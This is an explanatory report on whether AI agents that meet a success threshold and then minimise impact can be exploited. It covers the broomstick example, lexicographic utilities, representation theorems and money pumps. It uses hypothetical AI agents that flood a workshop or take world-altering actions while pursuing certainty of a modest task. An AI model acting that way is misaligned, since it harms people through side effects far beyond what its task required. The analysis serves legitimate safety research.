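# Agents that meet a threshold first and minimise impact second: can they be exploited?

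## What does it mean to meet a threshold first and minimise impact second?

AI safety researchers have proposed agents that meet a threshold first and minimise impact second as a way to keep capable systems modest. Such an agent has a primary objective, usually a task that someone has set, and success at it counts only up to a limit. When several options do equally well by that standard, the agent chooses among them by a secondary criterion. In most proposals this is low impact, which means the agent takes the option that changes the rest of the world least.

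The design is an alternative to the maximiser, an agent that always prefers more expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and an option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is under that option. Many safety researchers worry that a capable maximiser would push its goal to extremes that its designers never wanted, and setting a point at which the agent has enough looks like the natural remedy. But an agent that ranks one goal strictly above another falls outside expected utility theory. According to a well-known family of arguments, such agents will let others exploit them or will choose badly by their own standards. How far those arguments apply here depends on exactly where the limit sits.

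### The broomstick and the cauldron

The usual illustration comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick goes on fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, turns the story into a decision problem. Suppose Mickey wants the job done by 1pm and gives the broomstick this utility function:

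U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

The goal looks modest because it involves only one cauldron and one deadline. A few minutes of work should be enough to reach the maximum score of 1, and extra water on the floor doesn't raise it.

A maximiser with this utility function floods the workshop anyway. The broomstick has to choose between courses of action, and it can't be certain how any of them will turn out. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras may be faulty, or its memory may be corrupt. Arbital appeals here to Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give a probability of exactly 1 to a matter of fact. And because U is either 1 or 0, the expected value of U is simply the probability that the cauldron is full. If one more bucket raises that probability from 0.999 to 0.9991, then pouring it is an improvement, with nothing on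 the other side of the scales. There can then be an endless series of policies (complete plans of action) π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which takes more effort than the one before and scores higher:

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

Nate Soares told the same story in a talk at Google as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and published it as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*. He suggests the surplus water might guard against a leak in the cauldron, or against "full" turning out to mean slightly above the brim. In this version the score is bounded, and the trouble comes from maximising the expected score. *Mild optimization*, an article about agents that don't try too hard, makes the same point with an AI whose job is to paint one car pink, and which ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car above a plan with a 0.999 chance.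 If for every plan there is a better one that uses one more unit of energy, that alone is enough to make the agent use all the energy it can reach.

So a maximum on the utility function limits how good an outcome can be, but not how sure the agent tries to become.

Arbital's fix is to move the limit so that the broomstick accepts any policy whose expected utility is at least 0.95, which here means any policy that makes the cauldron at least 95% likely to be full. The broomstick can satisfy this condition completely. Policies with a 0.96 chance and a 0.9999 chance of a full cauldron both pass, and the second no longer counts as better. Arbital adds the hedge "we think" and warns that a single subprocess that tries to improve, say, memory efficiency as far as possible could bring back the open-ended behaviour.

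The condition allows the broomstick to stop but doesn't require it to. Arbital points out that flooding the workshop also gives a probability above 0.95, as does filling the cauldron neatly and then destroying the world at five past one. Since the condition doesn't determine which acceptable policy to choose, the secondary criterion has to.

### Where the proposal comes from

In 1955, Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing, in which an agent looks for an alternative that meets an aspiration level and does not optimise (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, *Satisficing*, 2022). He was describing how people decide when they can't find the best option. Safety researchers later adopted the idea as a way to restrain machines.

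Stuart Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), a post on a forum for rationality and AI safety, starts from the complaint that many pathological behaviours are compatible with being a satisficer. The definition doesn't require an agent to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal and leave the rest of the world alone, as people imagine a satisficer would. Armstrong lists features that would produce this behaviour. For example, other agents should learn little about the future from knowing that the satisficer exists, and the satisficer should not cause large impacts for small gains in utility.

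A commenter called Vaniver replied with something more compact. On Vaniver's account an ordinary satisficer has three parts: a function u(x) that scores each possible solution x, a threshold u₀, and an order in which it considers solutions. It takes the first solution that passes. The satisficer is well behaved if the order runs upward by a measure n(x) of "effort and negative externalities". Asked to keep a room at the right brightness, such an agent considers adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it almost certainly never gets there. In effect it solves this problem:

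minimise n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀, with x drawn from the set X of possible solutions.

Satisficing is attractive partly because it takes little computation, so Vaniver did not want an agent to carry out that minimisation exactly and accepted an order that rises only roughly. Another commenter in the same thread explained why n has to count side effects as well as effort. If "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" takes hardly more work than "make ten paperclips", an agent that considers only effort has little reason to avoid killing everyone.

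Arbital's *Low impact* describes the same proposal in words, using the example of curing cancer while minimising impact, and sketches how to turn impact into a number. If π₀ is a policy in which the AI does nothing, the impact of any other policy is the expected distance between the world that follows from it and the world that follows from π₀. Nobody has a distance measure that works well in all cases, and the article mostly lists ways in which candidates fail. To examine whether these agents can be exploited, we only need to assume that some such number exists and that lower is better.

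The SatisfIA project, described in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, still uses this idea. It gives its agents constraints to satisfy ("aspirations") instead of a function to maximise. The agents use the remaining freedom to favour safer actions, and one of the safety criteria is how much an action changes the environment. Agents following Vaniver's formula would take the action with the least impact, but SatisfIA's agents choose at random among some actions that look rather safe.

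### Goals in strict order

The phrase "threshold first, impact second" suggests a lexicographic preference, a ranking in which even the smallest difference in the first goal outweighs any difference in the second. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies such rankings for agents that act over many steps, and gives the example of an agent that puts reaching a goal first and, among the ways of reaching it, prefers the quickest.

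Other work on AI safety also uses strict rankings, often with the safety requirement on top. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, ranks an instruction to shut down above whatever task the machine is helping with. The agents in this report put the task first and safety second. An agent that put low impact first would do nothing, since by Arbital's measure doing nothing has an impact of zero and no other policy can have less. An agent that puts the task first does some work, and the secondary criterion can affect its choice of policy only because the task is limited.

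A more conventional design would avoid the strict order. One of the replies to Armstrong describes a satisficer as an agent whose utility function contains a negative term for disruption and effort. That agent is an ordinary maximiser that accepts a lower probability of success if this reduces impact enough, and the designer sets how much is enough. An agent with strictly ranked goals would not accept a lower probability of success for any reduction in impact.

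### Two places to put the limit

Vaniver's formula scores a solution x as if its result were known. Usually the result is uncertain, so each option is a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The formula doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to the individual outcomes or to the lottery as a whole, and the two readings define different agents.

On one reading the limit applies to outcomes. Choose a cap c and replace the value u of each outcome by min(u, c), so that anything above c counts as c. The capped lexicographic agent compares options by

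E[min(u, c)], higher being better, and, only if these are exactly equal, by E[impact], lower being better.

On the other reading the limit applies to the probability of success. Choose a required probability t. The probability-threshold agent picks the option that

minimises E[impact] subject to P(success) ≥ t, or, if no option reaches t, maximises P(success).

Engineers call a requirement of the form P(success) ≥ t a chance constraint.

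Suppose u is the fraction of the cauldron that ends up full, c is 0.9, and success means u reaches at least 0.9. If the broomstick fails, the cauldron ends up empty. The figures below are invented.

| Option | P(success) | E[min(u, 0.9)] | E[impact] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill once and stop | 0.96 | 0.864 | 2 |
| Fill, check, top up | 0.99 | 0.891 | 5 |
| Flood the workshop | 0.9999 | 0.89991 | 100 |
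| Flood the workshop and the street | 0.9999 | 0.89991 | 300 |

The capped lexicographic agent floods the workshop because doing so gains 0.00891 in expected capped value over the careful option, and no amount of impact can outweigh that gain. Impact affects its choice only between the two floods, which tie exactly on the first comparison, so the agent picks the one that leaves the street dry. The probability-threshold agent with t = 0.95 treats the last four options as equally good on the primary objective, fills the cauldron once and stops. With t = 0.98 it would check and top up. With t = 0.99999 no option qualifies, so the fallback rule applies and this agent also floods the workshop.

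Mickey's original broomstick is almost the same as the capped agent. Its utility function already had a maximum of 1, so capping it at 1 would change nothing. Adding impact as a tie-breaker would rarely matter, because uncertain options rarely tie exactly. Ties are common when outcomes are certain. If filling once were sure to work, it would tie with flooding at 0.9, and both agents would choose filling once. This helps to explain why a cap can look adequate in simple test worlds. For instance, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a thresholded lexicographic comparison to trajectories, which are complete records of a run, so the outcome is already known.

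The agents also treat partial success differently. Suppose there is another option that leaves the cauldron 89% full for certain. Its expected capped value is 0.89, so the capped agent prefers it to filling once and stopping, which has an expected capped value of 0.864. The probability-threshold agent counts the new option as a certain failure.

An agent that trades success against impact at a fixed rate could also choose sensibly from the same table. Suppose it maximises P(success) − λ × E[impact], where λ is the weight on each unit of impact. If λ is below about 0.0001, the agent floods the workshop, and if λ is above 0.48, it does nothing. Between those values it takes one of the two sensible options. That range is wide, but the designer has to choose a value inside it without seeing the table. A required probability of 95% is easier to state and defend, which is a good part of its appeal.

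Let s be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that P(success) = E[s]. The probability-threshold agent ranks options first by min(E[s], t), which applies the cap after averaging, whereas the capped agent ranks them first by E[min(u, c)], which applies the cap before averaging.

### Four axioms and three complaints

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries. The examples of violations come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four.

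- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and isn't indifferent either, violates it.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one, violates it.
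- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Someone who takes a sure $1 million over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, violates it, because the second pair is the first pair with an added one-in-three chance of nothing.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse. Someone who likes two candy bars better than one, but would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, for the second bar, violates it.

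Both agents satisfy the first two axioms, completeness and transitivity, provided that the probability-threshold agent also settles ties below t by impact. Each agent then ranks all options by one number and breaks ties by a second, so it can compare any two options and its preferences never form a cycle. The capped agent violates continuity. Let A be a full cauldron with impact 1, B a full cauldron with impact 2, and C an empty cauldron with impact 0. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. But any mixture of A with C, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of C, has a lower expected capped value than B, so no mixture beats B. The probability-threshold agent doesn't violate continuity in this case, since it would accept a 3% chance of C to reduce impact. It does violate continuity when A and B both have exactly the required probability of a full cauldron, because mixing any chance of C into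 A then puts the mixture below the threshold. Of the two agents, only the capped one satisfies independence.

What follows from breaking an axiom? Critics of such agents make three complaints that are easy to run together.

The first is exploitation by a money pump, a series of offers, all of which the agent foresees, through which it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each swap, first to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up $60 poorer with the original contract. A professor who looked ahead would refuse some of these trades, so Gustafsson then builds sequences that exploit agents with foresight too. Foresight matters to the argument because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't show anything wrong with your preferences.

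An agent makes a dominated choice when it takes an option that is worse than an available alternative in at least one respect or circumstance it cares about, and better in none. For example, a broomstick makes a dominated choice if it floods both the workshop and the street when flooding only the workshop would give the same chance of a full cauldron. Every victim of a money pump ends up with a dominated result, but an agent can also end up with one when nobody is exploiting it.

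The remaining complaint is that no utility function represents the agent's preferences. Such a function would give each outcome a single real number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all four axioms, so violating continuity is enough to rule it out. This result only concerns which mathematics can describe the agent. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects that writers on AI safety have cited the theorem as if it showed that any agent without a utility function will pursue dominated strategies. The theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and showing that such an agent will incur a loss takes a separate argument, with premises that one may reject. Gustafsson offers such arguments for each of the axioms, but concedes that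 the result for continuity is only almost a money pump.

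## Why can no single number represent these preferences?

The capped lexicographic agent compares options by two numbers, expected capped value and expected impact. Most of the mathematics of decision-making assumes that an agent has a single score to maximise, but this agent has no expected utility function and, in general, no ordinal one either. An ordinal utility function only has to give better options higher numbers, while an expected utility function must also give each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers.

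The continuity example already rules out expected utility. If A (a full cauldron with impact 1) gets a higher number than B (a full cauldron with impact 2), then a lottery between A and C (an empty cauldron) has a higher average than B's number when the chance of C is small enough, but the agent still prefers B.

### Debreu's argument

Ordinal utility is harder to rule out, because the function could follow any formula. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example of a ranking that no utility function can represent, which orders the points of a plane by their first coordinate, breaking ties by their second. *Decision Processes*, Suppes's 1955 review of the volume that contained Debreu's paper, states the example in one sentence. Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give the proof in a few lines.

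In the broomstick example, let s be an option's expected capped value, which can be any real number from 0 to 0.9, and consider only two levels of expected impact, 1 and 2. Suppose some function V(s, impact) assigns a real number to every combination of s and impact, with better combinations getting higher numbers.

1. For each s the agent prefers less impact, so V(s, 1) > V(s, 2). These two numbers mark the ends of an interval on the real line.
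2. If s′ is greater than s, the agent prefers s′ even with the higher impact, so V(s′, 2) > V(s, 1). The interval for s′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, all the picks are different.
4. So every real number from 0 to 0.9 now has a fraction of its own. But the fractions are countable, which means that a single endless list can include them all, and no such list can include all the real numbers from 0 to 0.9. Therefore V doesn't exist.

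Two levels of impact were enough to produce the contradiction. It arises because the primary objective has too many levels for each to have its own interval on the number line. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, give the exact condition: a lexicographic ranking has an ordinal utility function if and only if every goal except the last takes only countably many values. If s could only be a fraction, for instance, we could list all its values, assign each a separate interval, make these intervals short enough to fit within an interval of length 1, and fit the whole impact scale into each.

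That condition matters for machines because a computer that stores probabilities to a fixed number of digits distinguishes only finitely many of them, and Dean proves that any countable set of options has an ordinal utility function. Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, remarks that the set of alternatives is finite in all practical examples. So Debreu's argument applies to an idealised agent that can tell any two real numbers apart. But the argument against expected utility works even if every probability has to be a fraction, because the chance of C can still be as small as we like.

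The probability-threshold agent ranks options that reach the required probability t by expected impact alone, so one number is enough to represent that ranking. It ranks options below t by probability of success and breaks ties by impact, so Debreu's argument applies to those options.

### Hausner's vectors

The 1954 volume also contained a paper by Melvin Hausner showing that most of expected utility theory holds without continuity. Hausner proved that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, we can still give every outcome a utility, but the utility is a vector, a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent averages each entry over the possible outcomes and compares the averages lexicographically. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the three axioms.

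For the capped agent, the vector of an outcome is (min(u, c), −impact), with a minus sign because lower impact is better. The probability-threshold agent has no such vector because it violates independence. It first compares options by min(P(success), t), and a gamble's score on this measure isn't always the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. With t = 0.95, certain success scores 0.95 and certain failure scores 0, which average to 0.475, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5.

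An ordinary utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit: we can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant without changing any preference. Vectors leave more freedom. We can add a constant vector and multiply by any lower triangular matrix with positive entries on its diagonal. For a vector (s, −i), where i is impact, this means

new success entry = a·s + b, with a > 0,
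new impact entry = d·(−i) + k·s + e, with d > 0 and k any number at all.

Adding a multiple of s to the impact entry doesn't change the agent's choices, because the agent compares that entry only when two options have the same s, and then both get the same addition. An agent with the vector (s, −i) therefore makes exactly the same choices as one with the vector (s, −i + 1000s), so nothing in the agent's preferences settles how much impact a unit of success is worth. But adding even a millionth of −i to the success entry would change some choices, because a large enough difference in impact would then outweigh a small difference in success.

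*Beyond Scalar Rewards* overstates Hausner's theorem by saying that the vectors have finite length whatever the set of outcomes. Nakamura (2000) explains in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* that Hausner's axioms in general give vectors with infinitely many entries, and that the length is guaranteed to be finite only if the space of lotteries has finite dimension. A finite set of outcomes ensures this. With n outcomes, n − 1 probabilities are enough to specify a lottery, and n − 1 entries are enough for the vector. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no finite limit. For example, an agent might have an endless list of commandments, each with absolute priority over all the later ones. If for each commandment there is an outcome in which the agent keeps only that one, no finite vector can represent all the priorities. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly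 independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove a version of the theorem for any convex set of lotteries and show that the priorities can have any order type, including one in which another priority lies between any two.

A finite set of outcomes is sufficient but not necessary. The broomstick can leave the cauldron at any of infinitely many water levels, and the capped agent still needs only two entries. Nakamura's example is someone who ranks gambles by expected gain and breaks ties by lower variance. The amounts of money can be any numbers in an interval, yet the vector (x, −x²) is enough, because between gambles with the same mean, the one with the lower variance also has the lower average square. Nakamura also supplies the missing axiom. To keep the vectors to at most n entries, continuity may fail at most n − 1 times in succession down a chain of ever worse options, so the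 axiom for n = 1 is ordinary continuity.

### One infinitely bad outcome

The main theorem of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* avoids the problem of length by constructing a vector with exactly two entries. It starts from a single outcome, called the catastrophe here, and an axiom named Safety First. The axiom requires every lottery with a nonzero chance of the catastrophe to be worse than every lottery with no chance of it.

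This breaks continuity. Suppose the agent prefers one safe lottery, p, to another, q, and prefers both to the catastrophe. Continuity requires some probability α at which a mixture giving p with probability α and the catastrophe otherwise is exactly as good as q. For every α below 1, the mixture contains some chance of catastrophe, so it is worse than q. At α = 1, the mixture is simply p, which is better than q, so no α makes the two equally good.

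Suppose that continuity does hold among the safe lotteries, and that the other three axioms hold everywhere. Then an ordinary utility function u′ covers the safe outcomes, and the full utility is

u(o) = (0, u′(o)) if the outcome o is safe, and u(o) = (−1, 0) if o is the catastrophe.

The average for a lottery with probability α of staying safe is (α − 1, α × the expected u′ given safety). So the agent compares the chances of safety first, and compares the expected u′ given safety only if those chances are equal. An option with a 1% chance of catastrophe and an expected u′ of 1 otherwise gets (−0.01, 0.99). The agent prefers this to an option with a 2% chance of catastrophe and an expected u′ of 100 otherwise, which gets (−0.02, 98).

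Replacing the catastrophe with "the cauldron isn't full" and setting u′ to minus impact gives a broomstick that treats success as all or nothing. It differs from the capped agent only in how it ranks failures. The theorem makes all catastrophes equally bad, so its preferences ignore how much damage a failed attempt does, while the capped agent counts impact whether or not it succeeds. The capped agent seems the better design, because a broomstick can flood the street and still leave the cauldron empty.

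### Why a large weight is often good enough

In a particular situation, an agent with an ordinary utility function can often make all the same choices. Suppose the agent has a finite menu of options. Let g be the smallest difference in s between any two options that differ in s at all, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest expected impact on the menu. Now replace the lexicographic comparison with a score:

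score = W × s − impact.

If one option has a higher s than another, it gains at least W × g from the first term and loses at most R from the second. So whenever W is greater than R/g, the option with the higher s ranks higher. If two options have the same s, the first terms cancel and the one with less impact ranks higher, which gives exactly the lexicographic ranking. With a smallest gap of 0.001 and an impact range of 10, any W above 10,000 is large enough.

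The broomstick's five options range in impact from 0 to 300, and the smallest gap in their expected capped value is 0.00891, so R/g is about 33,670. A utility maximiser that gives expected capped value a weight of 34,000 therefore ranks all five options as the capped agent does. It also floods the workshop, so the flood does not result from lacking a utility function.

However, no single weight W works for every menu, even though each finite menu has a weight that works. For any W, we can offer two options where one has an s higher by 1/(2W) and an impact higher by 1. If W = 10,000, the difference in s is 0.00005. The weighted agent gives up that much success because it is worth only 0.5 on its scale and giving it up saves 1 unit of impact, while the lexicographic agent chooses the option with higher s. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that an ordinary scalar reward may be enough for a specific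 task in a known, fixed environment. The vectors are for specifying a goal without knowing where the agent will have to pursue it.

When a menu has infinitely many options, it can be impossible for any weight to reproduce the lexicographic agent's choice from that menu. Suppose the broomstick can choose any failure probability x between 0 and 1, with success worth 1 and an impact of 1 − √x, so that accepting a small risk reduces impact by much more. The lexicographic agent chooses x = 0. The weighted agent maximises W(1 − x) − (1 − √x), which gives x = 1/(4W²). This is above zero for every finite W, but for W = 10,000 it is only one chance in 400 million.

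Disagreements of this kind stay small as long as impact has a limited range. If the weighted agent gives up some s to reduce impact, it can't reduce impact by more than R, so it can't give up more than R/W of s. With a range of 10 and a weight of a million, it never gives up more than 0.00001. If impact has no upper limit, the weighted agent will give up any amount of success for a large enough reduction in impact, which many designers would probably want it to do.

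### Infinitesimal utilities

We could also keep a single number and enlarge the number system. Mathematicians have number systems with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Let ε be one of them, and define

utility = s − ε × impact.

Any real difference in s now outweighs any finite difference in impact, because ε times a finite number is infinitesimal. If two options have the same s, the one with less impact gets the higher utility. This is the earlier weighted score with an infinite weight. Such numbers violate the Archimedean property, which says that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number. Economists often call continuity the Archimedean axiom for the same reason. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* treats lexicographically ordered vectors and numbers with infinitesimals as two forms of the same kind of representation,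 so a program can simply store s and impact as a pair.

Infinitesimals also show how narrowly continuity fails. With success worth 1, the full cauldron A has utility 1 − ε, its higher-impact counterpart B has 1 − 2ε, and the empty cauldron C has 0. No real probability makes a mixture of A and C exactly as good as B, but giving C the infinitesimal probability ε/(1 − ε) does.

Economists have used such probabilities for other reasons. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, keeps real-valued utilities but replaces zero probabilities with infinitesimal ones, so that an agent can reason about the consequences of an event it considered almost impossible. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* weakens the Archimedean axiom for a similar purpose. Under the weaker axiom, an agent can believe that a die is infinitely more likely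 to land on a side than on an edge, and on an edge than on a corner. Such beliefs are useful in game theory, where a player may not want to rule out any of an opponent's moves entirely.

### Is an agent without a utility function irrational?

*Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) reports an argument that no reasonable individual can have lexicographic preferences, because a utility function should be able to represent reasonable preferences. As stated, the argument assumes what it needs to prove.

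Knoblauch makes a narrower objection, that the argument can't apply to groups. Suppose each executive in a team has an ordinary utility function. The top executive decides between two alternatives unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the decision to her second in command, and so on down. The team's preferences are lexicographic and may have no utility function, even though every member has one and the procedure is sensible. An agent that puts its task first and impact second is much like a team of two, and it is hard to see why the procedure should become irrational when a single machine carries it out.

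Debreu's argument is also a poor reason to call the agent irrational, because it depends on how finely the agent measures success. If the agent rounded every probability to a thousand decimal places, an ordinal utility function could represent its preferences. It would behave almost exactly as before, so the rounding would not correct any irrationality in its choices.

Is there another reason for a rational agent to satisfy continuity? McCarthy and colleagues note that writers often call it a technical condition that simplifies the mathematics. They also repeat a common counterexample, much like that of the second candy bar, in which it seems at least permissible to refuse any risk of being tortured to death in return for an extra dollar. This example supports strict priorities in general better than it supports the broomstick's. Most people who would refuse the dollar are thinking of something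 so terrible that no amount of money could make up for it, and a cauldron that isn't full is not that bad. The capped agent would accept any finite amount of extra impact to raise its expected capped value by one part in a billion. One can reasonably object to those priorities, but the same objection applies to a maximiser with a real-valued utility function and a large enough weight on the task.

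## Can an agent with strictly ranked goals be money-pumped?

The capped lexicographic agent has no utility function, and many writers on AI safety have taken that as a sign that someone could exploit it. The agent doesn't care about money, but an exploiter can take anything the victim would rather keep, as Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The broomstick cares first about the expected capped amount of water in the cauldron and, when options tie on that, about keeping expected impact low. Suppose a neighbour wants the broomstick to dig a ditch for nothing in return, and digging it adds 1 unit of impact.

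### Why ordinary money pumps fail

The simplest money pump is a loop of trades, like the professor's swaps of contracts. The capped agent can't be pumped this way because its preferences never form a cycle. Once a trade has moved it up its ranking, no further trade it accepts can bring it back to where it started.

Cleverer pumps use chance events and later choices, and they turn the agent's predictions about its own behaviour against it. Suppose the village well is open with probability 0.9. If it is open, the broomstick can fill the cauldron by hand (capped value 0.9, impact 2) or with a hose (0.9, impact 4). If it is closed, the broomstick can fill the cauldron to 45% from a rain barrel (0.45, impact 3) or give up (0, impact 0). An agent with foresight reasons backwards from the last choice, which decision theorists call backward induction. At the open well it would fill by hand, and at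 the closed well it would use the barrel. We can also compare whole plans before the broomstick sets out:

| Plan (if open; if closed) | Expected capped value | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| By hand; rain barrel | 0.855 | 2.1 |
| By hand; give up | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Hose; rain barrel | 0.855 | 3.9 |
| Hose; give up | 0.81 | 3.6 |

The plan that the broomstick finds by reasoning backwards is also the best of the four at the outset. This holds in every finite decision tree. Let v be the vector (expected capped value, −expected impact) for one branch of the tree, and let p be the probability of reaching that branch. If the agent replaces v with a better vector v′, the vector of the whole plan changes by

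p × (v′ − v).

Multiplying the difference by a positive p doesn't change which entry is the first nonzero one, or whether that entry is positive. So any change that improves a branch improves the whole plan, and an agent that picks the best option at every later choice ends up with the best plan overall. This holds because the vectors are linear in probabilities, which Hausner's theorem guarantees for any agent that satisfies independence.

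Refusing every offer is one of the plans in the tree. The agent's chosen plan is at least as good as that one, so the agent can't end up with a worse version of what it could have kept by refusing. For example, before the broomstick sets out, the neighbour might offer to hold it to the plan in the first row in return for the ditch. The broomstick refuses, because it expects to follow that plan anyway. An agent that violates independence might expect its later self to abandon the plan, and might give something up to prevent that. Gustafsson's money pump exploits such agents in this way.

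The capped agent is safe from loss even without foresight. If it judges each trade as if it were the last, it may miss a better deal later. But each trade it accepts improves on what it holds at the time, so by the same linearity it can't end up with worse prospects than if it had refused every trade.

### Long tasks and unlimited impact

A broomstick that works for weeks faces too many branches to list. The standard model of such tasks is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of several states and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves a similar result for these processes. With lexicographic rewards, some fixed, non-random policy is optimal from every starting state. An agent that follows it never reaches a state in which it would prefer another plan.

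The proof deals with the goals one at a time. In each state, it keeps only the actions that are best for the first goal. All policies that use only these actions are equally good on the first goal, so choosing among them is an ordinary single-reward problem, and the standard theorem for such problems guarantees a policy that is best for the second goal. Constrained decision processes, in which the agent maximises one expected total subject to limits on others, have no such guarantee. Their best policy may have to pick actions at random, and the best fixed policy may depend on where the agent starts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes this difference to independence, which constrained problems violate and lexicographic ones satisfy.

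The theorem has three assumptions. First, there must be finitely many states and actions. Second, preferences must be memoryless, meaning that past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except that some events may end the task. A cap on a running total breaks this second assumption, because another bucket of water is worth something when the cauldron is half full but nothing when it is full. The designer can avoid this by including the current water level in the state and rewarding only the final level. Third, the agent must discount each goal over time, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

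Discounting the first goal causes a problem here, though discounting is a common and usually harmless assumption. If the broomstick discounts that goal by even a thousandth per minute, filling the cauldron at 12:50 is strictly better than filling it at 12:51, and the agent will accept any amount of impact to save that minute. Designers would do better to leave the first goal undiscounted and set a deadline. Mickey's broomstick has to finish by 1pm, so its decision tree is finite and backward induction works without discounting. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also leaves the probability of safety undiscounted in its leading example, so the theorem doesn't apply to that example.

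An ordinary money pump can work when lotteries have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the broomstick is certain to fill the cauldron, and its impact will be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The expected impact is infinite because each term adds 1. The neighbour runs a second lottery with the same odds and shows the broomstick the result, say 8. He offers to replace the broomstick's own unresolved lottery with a fixed impact of 8, plus 1 for the ditch. The broomstick agrees because 9 is less than infinity, and it would have agreed whatever the result. The neighbour therefore always gets his ditch, and the broomstick ends up with its original lottery made worse by 1 unit, even though it can foresee this.

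The same trick works on an ordinary expected utility maximiser with unbounded utilities, so the strict ranking of goals isn't to blame. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, identifies which agents avoid this kind of problem. He strengthens independence to cover infinitely many cases: if one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in some case with positive probability, it is better overall. He proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy this principle if and only if bounded lexicographic utilities represent them. The capped agent's first entry can't exceed the cap, so the agent only needs an upper limit on its impact measure. With that limit, it satisfies the stronger principle and still violates continuity.

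### Gustafsson's two near-pumps

Gustafsson uses two decision problems, the Lexi-Optimist Pump and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, to argue against violating continuity. In both, the agent pays a fixed price for a change in probability that the exploiter can make as small as they like.

The Lexi-Optimist prefers A to B and B to C, and also prefers every mixture of A and C to B, however small the chance of A. In the broomstick's case, suppose A is a full cauldron with impact 3, B is an empty cauldron with impact 1, and C is an empty cauldron with impact 3. An empty cauldron with impact 2 is then slightly better than C but still worse than B. Because the agent prefers every mixture of A and C to B, and B to this improved C, it will trade the improved C for any of the mixtures.

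1. At the choice node, the broomstick has an empty cauldron and an impact of 2. The neighbour offers it a ticket in return for the ditch. If the broomstick declines, it keeps what it has.
2. If it accepts, a chance node follows. With probability q, the neighbour has to fill the cauldron, and otherwise he owes nothing. The impact is 3 either way.

Accepting raises the expected capped value from 0 to 0.9q, so the broomstick digs the ditch for any q above zero, even one in a billion.

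Here A is a full cauldron with impact 2, B is a full cauldron with impact 4, and C is an empty cauldron with impact 2. The Lexi-Pessimist also prefers A to B and B to C, but it prefers B to every mixture of A and C, however likely A is. A full cauldron with impact 3 is worse than A but better than B, so the agent prefers it to every such mixture too.

1. At the choice node, the broomstick expects to have a full cauldron with probability q and an empty one otherwise, with impact 2. The neighbour offers to guarantee a full cauldron in return for the ditch.
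2. If it accepts, it has a full cauldron and an impact of 3 for certain. If it declines, the chance node decides whether the cauldron is full.

Accepting raises the expected capped value from 0.9q to 0.9, so the broomstick accepts for every q below 1. If q is 0.999999999, the neighbour gets his ditch in return for removing a one-in-a-billion risk.

The broomstick buys lottery tickets and insurance on terms that almost anyone else would refuse. Both purchases are the same trade, 0.0000000009 of expected capped value for 1 unit of impact. An agent with linear vectors therefore has to accept both offers or neither, even though the insurance sounds much more sensible than the ticket. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) notes that practically every textbook on decision theory mentions the objection to continuity that the second candy bar illustrates.

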